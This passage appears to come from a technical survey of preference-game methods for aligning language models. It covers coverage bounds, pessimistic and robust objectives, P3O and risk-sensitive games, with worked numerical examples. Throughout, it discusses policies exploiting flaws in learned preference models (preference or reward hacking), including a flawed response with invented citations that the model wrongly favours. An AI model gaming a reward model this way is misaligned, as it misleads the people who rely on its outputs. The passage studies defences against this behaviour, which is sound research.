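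A preference model can avoid this problem only by generalizing from common responses to rare ones. Lee and colleagues describe each response by $d$ known numerical features and assume that a fixed matrix combines the features of two responses into a preference probability. Comparisons of ordinary responses can then determine the whole matrix, and therefore the preferences for unseen responses. Their method's cumulative shortfall over $T$ rounds grows as $d^4(\log T)^2/(\tau\,C_{\min})$, where $C_{\min}$ reflects how well the available responses cover the features. This fast rate also holds for strongly convex penalties other than KL. But the model's features often fail to capture an exploitable flaw, and the assumption is then false.

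Kang considers a weaker goal than finding the full equilibrium, which is choosing the top-ranked response in the scalar-reward setting. The expected loss from choosing the wrong response shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons sampled from $\mu$. This rate does not depend on the KL coefficient, because the reward is fitted before any KL penalty applies. The proof requires the best response to lead by a fixed margin under every candidate reward function. It also gives no value for the rate, which must be slow if $\mu$ seldom produces the responses that matter. For example, two reward functions that differ only on a one-in-a-million response are nearly indistinguishable until the data include that response.

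### Why fixed data may not be enough

Ye and colleagues are less hopeful about fixed datasets. Their offline method is pessimistic. It keeps every preference function whose predictions on the recorded pairs are close to those of the best fit, and it chooses the policy with the best payoff under the least favorable function and against the strongest rival. They prove that, with high probability, this policy falls short of the game's value by at most

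$$4b\sqrt{C/n}, \qquad b^2 = 2\log(N/\delta).$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest value of a ratio over all rivals and candidate preference functions. The numerator is the square of the function's average error when the true equilibrium plays the rival, and the denominator is the function's mean squared error on the data. The bound has no explicit factor of $\tau$, but the equilibrium in the numerator depends on $\tau$. With 100,000 comparisons and $\log(N/\delta) = 10$, which is low for a neural network, the bound is $0.057\sqrt C$. It exceeds one half once $C$ passes about 80.

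They argue that $C$ is probably enormous for language models. They cite a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues, in which the average likelihood ratio between the policy and its starting model passed $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, during RLHF training. They also considered using responses from Gemma-7B-it to align the smaller Gemma-2B-it, and measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 nats between the two models.

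The first figure applies directly to the game, since a policy can reach a ratio of $e^{25}$ only if $\tau$ is 0.04 or less. The second figure concerns the choice of data. A regularized equilibrium could move 456.4 nats from its reference only if $\tau$ were below 0.0011, so at any ordinary $\tau$ the penalty would keep the trained policy close to the 2B model and far from the 7B model's data.

Neither figure measures $C$. Likelihood ratios compare the probabilities of exact texts, while $C$ compares the errors of preference functions. If all the candidate functions generalize well, $C$ can be small even when no text in the data matches what the policy writes. The figures rule out a guarantee based on likelihood ratios, but they do not show how well real preference models generalize.

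Ye and colleagues respond by collecting new comparisons during training. In each round, a main policy plays the equilibrium of the current $\hat P$, and a second policy, the *enhancer*, looks for responses whose comparison with the main policy's responses is most uncertain. In practice, the enhancer samples four responses and keeps the winner of a small tournament. After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a win rate of 17.7% on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 9.4% for IPO trained on fixed data. The online version also received more labels, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from better-placed comparisons.

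### Pessimism and responses nobody compared

With scalar rewards, pessimism gives low scores to responses outside the data, and a policy that maximizes the score avoids them. This can work well. In the tests of *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, it made the KL penalty unnecessary. The natural version for a game, with $\mathcal P$ as the set of preference functions consistent with the data, is

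$$\max_\pi\; \min_{\pi'}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal P}\; P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Gupta and colleagues show that this version can have the opposite effect. Their example has three responses and no KL penalty. The data establish that $y_1$ always beats $y_2$ but contain no comparisons with $y_3$, so any preference between $y_3$ and the others is possible. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ be the policy's probabilities of playing $y_1$ and $y_3$. If the rival always plays $y_3$, the worst case is that $y_3$ beats both other responses. The policy then wins only half of the contests in which it also plays $y_3$, so its win rate is $\pi_3/2$. If the rival always plays $y_1$, the worst case is that $y_1$ beats $y_3$, and the policy's win rate is $\pi_1/2$. The smaller of these two win rates is largest when $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are both one half.

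The pessimistic policy therefore gives an untested response half the time. If $y_3$ is worthless, "always $y_1$" wins 75% of comparisons with this policy. (The paper's formula gives 100%, apparently because it counts ties between $y_1$ and itself as wins.) The problem gets worse with more unseen responses, and for a language model almost every possible response is unseen. With 99 unseen responses, by the same argument, the policy gives $y_1$ and each of the others 1% of the time. If all 99 are worthless, it wins only 0.5% of comparisons with "always $y_1$".

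A KL penalty reduces the problem, because the rival also has to pay for leaving $\mu$. The pessimistic policy is a best reply to some mixture of rivals and preference functions, so its likelihood ratios obey the usual limit of $e^{1/\tau}$. If $\mu$ gives $y_3$ once in a million responses, the policy at $\tau = 0.1$ can give it at most 2.2% of the time. For a weak penalty, equating the two worst cases gives a share of about

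$$\tfrac12 - \tau\log\frac{\mu(y_1)}{\mu(y_3)}.$$

With the rest of $\mu$ split evenly between $y_1$ and $y_2$, this is 24% at $\tau = 0.02$ and 40% at $\tau = 0.008$.

### Restricting the opponent

Gupta and colleagues propose restricting the rival to *covered* policies. Policies are covered if, when one plays another, the mean squared disagreement between any two functions in $\mathcal P$ is at most $C$ times as large as on the data, for a constant $C \ge 1$. Every policy whose likelihood ratio to the data-generating policy is at most $\sqrt C$ is covered. In the example, the rival can no longer play $y_3$, and the best policy is "always $y_1$".

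Let $\varepsilon$ bound the average disagreement between any two functions in $\mathcal P$ on pairs from the data. The resulting policy wins at least

$$\tfrac12 - 2\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$$

of true comparisons with any covered rival. The proof compares it with the covered policy $\nu$ that does best under the true preferences. No covered rival beats $\nu$ more than half the time. The pessimistic policy's worst case is at least as good as that of $\nu$, because pessimism selects for the best worst case. And the worst case for $\nu$ differs from the truth by no more than the disagreement within $\mathcal P$, which coverage limits. The proof uses plain win rates and leaves out the KL terms.

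For rivals with likelihood ratios up to 10, $C$ is 100, and the guarantee is positive only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0006. The factor of 2 seems avoidable because disagreements never exceed 1, so their mean square is at most their mean. Without that factor, the guarantee would be $\tfrac12 - \sqrt{C\varepsilon}$, and the threshold would rise to 0.0025.

The guarantee does not cover responses outside the data, and one of these may beat the restricted policy every time. It still holds when large gaps in the data make unilateral coverage impossible.

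### The P3O objective

Neither the set $\mathcal P$ nor the set of covered policies is practical to compute for a language model. P3O, the method that Gupta and colleagues tested on summaries and dialogue, approximates both. It replaces the restriction on the rival with a KL penalty for leaving the data-generating policy, and gives this penalty a weight $\alpha$ relative to the usual one. The rival's best reply then has an explicit formula, but that formula puts a logarithm outside an average, which small samples estimate with a bias. P3O therefore substitutes a specific opponent $\bar\pi_\alpha$, a geometric mixture of the data-generating policy and a running average of the trained policy's past versions. Finally, it replaces membership in $\mathcal P$ with a penalty for departing from the best fit $\hat P$:

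$$J(\pi, P) = P(\pi \succ \bar\pi_\alpha) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{data}}(\hat P \| P).$$

The last term averages the divergence between the two models' predictions over pairs from the data. Training adjusts the policy to raise $J$ and adjusts $P$ to lower it. (The paper prints a minus sign before the last term, but that would reward $P$ for moving away from $\hat P$.) If the policy shifts toward responses that the data rarely include, $P$ can score them lower with little increase in the last term. If the data contain many such comparisons, scoring them lower increases the term more, and a large $\lambda$ makes $P$ follow the data more closely.

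Substituting a specific opponent gives an upper bound on the intended objective, so a policy with a high $J$ may still have a poor worst case. A further problem arises when $\alpha = 0$, because the opponent is then just the running average of the policy. Gupta and colleagues used this setting in the language-model experiments because the reference and data-generating policies were similar. If training converged, the policy would equal its average, and its win rate against that average would be exactly one half under every antisymmetric $P$. Changing $P$ could not lower the policy's score, so the penalty would return $P$ to $\hat P$, and the policy would be the ordinary regularized equilibrium under $\hat P$.

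With $\alpha = 0$, the pessimism therefore acts only while the policy is changing, by lowering the scores of responses the policy has recently begun to favor. That may explain why P3O resisted hacking for the length of those experiments, but it does not provide the guarantee for the restricted game. With $\alpha$ above zero, the opponent stays closer to the data, and some pessimism remains even after training settles.

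### Robust preference games

Ahmed and colleagues define the set of plausible preferences differently. For a prompt with a finite list of responses, they allow every antisymmetric $P$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{kl}\big(P(i \succ j),\, \hat P(i \succ j)\big) \le \rho,$$

where $\mathrm{kl}$ is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes with the given probabilities. The robust policy maximizes its payoff against the worst rival and the worst $P$ in this set. By construction, its payoff under any preferences in the set is at least the optimal worst-case value. If $P^*$ lies in the set, the guarantee applies to real readers.

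The radius $\rho$ determines which errors the guarantee covers. Reversing a slim majority, from 51% to 49%, requires a radius of only 0.0008, so a small $\rho$ protects against the fragile consensus that motivated the method. A consistent bias requires a much larger one. If $\hat P$ gives a flawed response a 90% chance of beating an alternative and readers choose it 30% of the time, correcting that one pair requires 1.03. With eight candidate responses, correcting the same error in all seven of the flawed response's pairs requires 7.2. Every pair also counts equally toward $\rho$, whether the data contain a thousand comparisons of it or none. The set is therefore better suited to small, scattered errors than to the large, consistent ones that preference hacking tends to exploit.

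Finding the exact robust policy is hard because, even for a fixed policy, finding the worst rival and preferences means minimizing a concave function, which is NP-hard in general. Ahmed and colleagues instead solve a game with four players: the policy, its rival, the preferences, and a penalty $\gamma$ for using up the budget. Apart from a small truncation error, the value of this game never exceeds the robust value. It falls short by at most $\rho\gamma_{\min}$, where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest penalty allowed, and an extra condition removes this gap. The convergence proof requires $\gamma_{\min} \ge 1/(4\tau)$, so at $\tau = 0.05$ the gap can be as large as $5\rho$. That is negligible for $\rho = 0.0008$, but too large for the guarantee to be useful at $\rho = 7.2$.

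The algorithm approaches a solution of the substitute game at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ and must track a probability for every pair of candidate responses. In small games with known preferences, it achieved a better worst-case payoff than Nash-MD on every prompt. According to the paper, these experiments illustrate the method but do not verify the guarantee.

### Risk-sensitive games

A policy can win most comparisons and still lose badly in a few kinds of comparison. Horwitz and colleagues therefore replace the average win rate with a *risk measure*, which gives more weight to bad outcomes, such as the average over the worst 20% of the opponent's responses. Suppose one response always beats 90% of the opponent's responses and always loses to the rest, while another beats each of them 80% of the time. The first has the higher average win rate, 90% to 80%, but over its worst 20% it wins only 50%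 of the time, while the second still wins 80%.

The equilibrium keeps its form, with the risk-adjusted win rate in the exponent. Scores like the one in this example still lie between 0 and 1, so the likelihood-ratio limits don't change. The game also stays symmetric enough for one policy to train against itself. The proof of fast convergence requires $\tau$ to exceed $2\bar\lambda$, where $\bar\lambda$ depends on the risk measure. When the penalty is weak, the proof therefore covers only a little risk aversion.

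This kind of caution addresses the spread of outcomes under $\hat P$, not uncertainty about $\hat P$. In the invented-citations example, it would penalize the flawed response $h$, which loses every contest with $g$. But if $\hat P$ wrongly rates a flawed response as beating everything, that response has no bad outcomes to penalize and gets the best possible score. Concentrating on the worst 20% of contests can also magnify the average error in $\hat P$ against the opponent by up to a factor of five.

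Horwitz and colleagues prove that the shortfall from learning on fixed data shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, as in the ordinary game, with constants that grow with risk aversion. In their tests, risk-sensitive policies had no statistically significant loss in preference win rate, and their safety win rates improved across held-out kinds of harm. They report that the basic method requires no extra computation. But estimates of a risk measure from a few sampled opponents are biased, and removing that bias requires a second process that tracks and corrects it during training.
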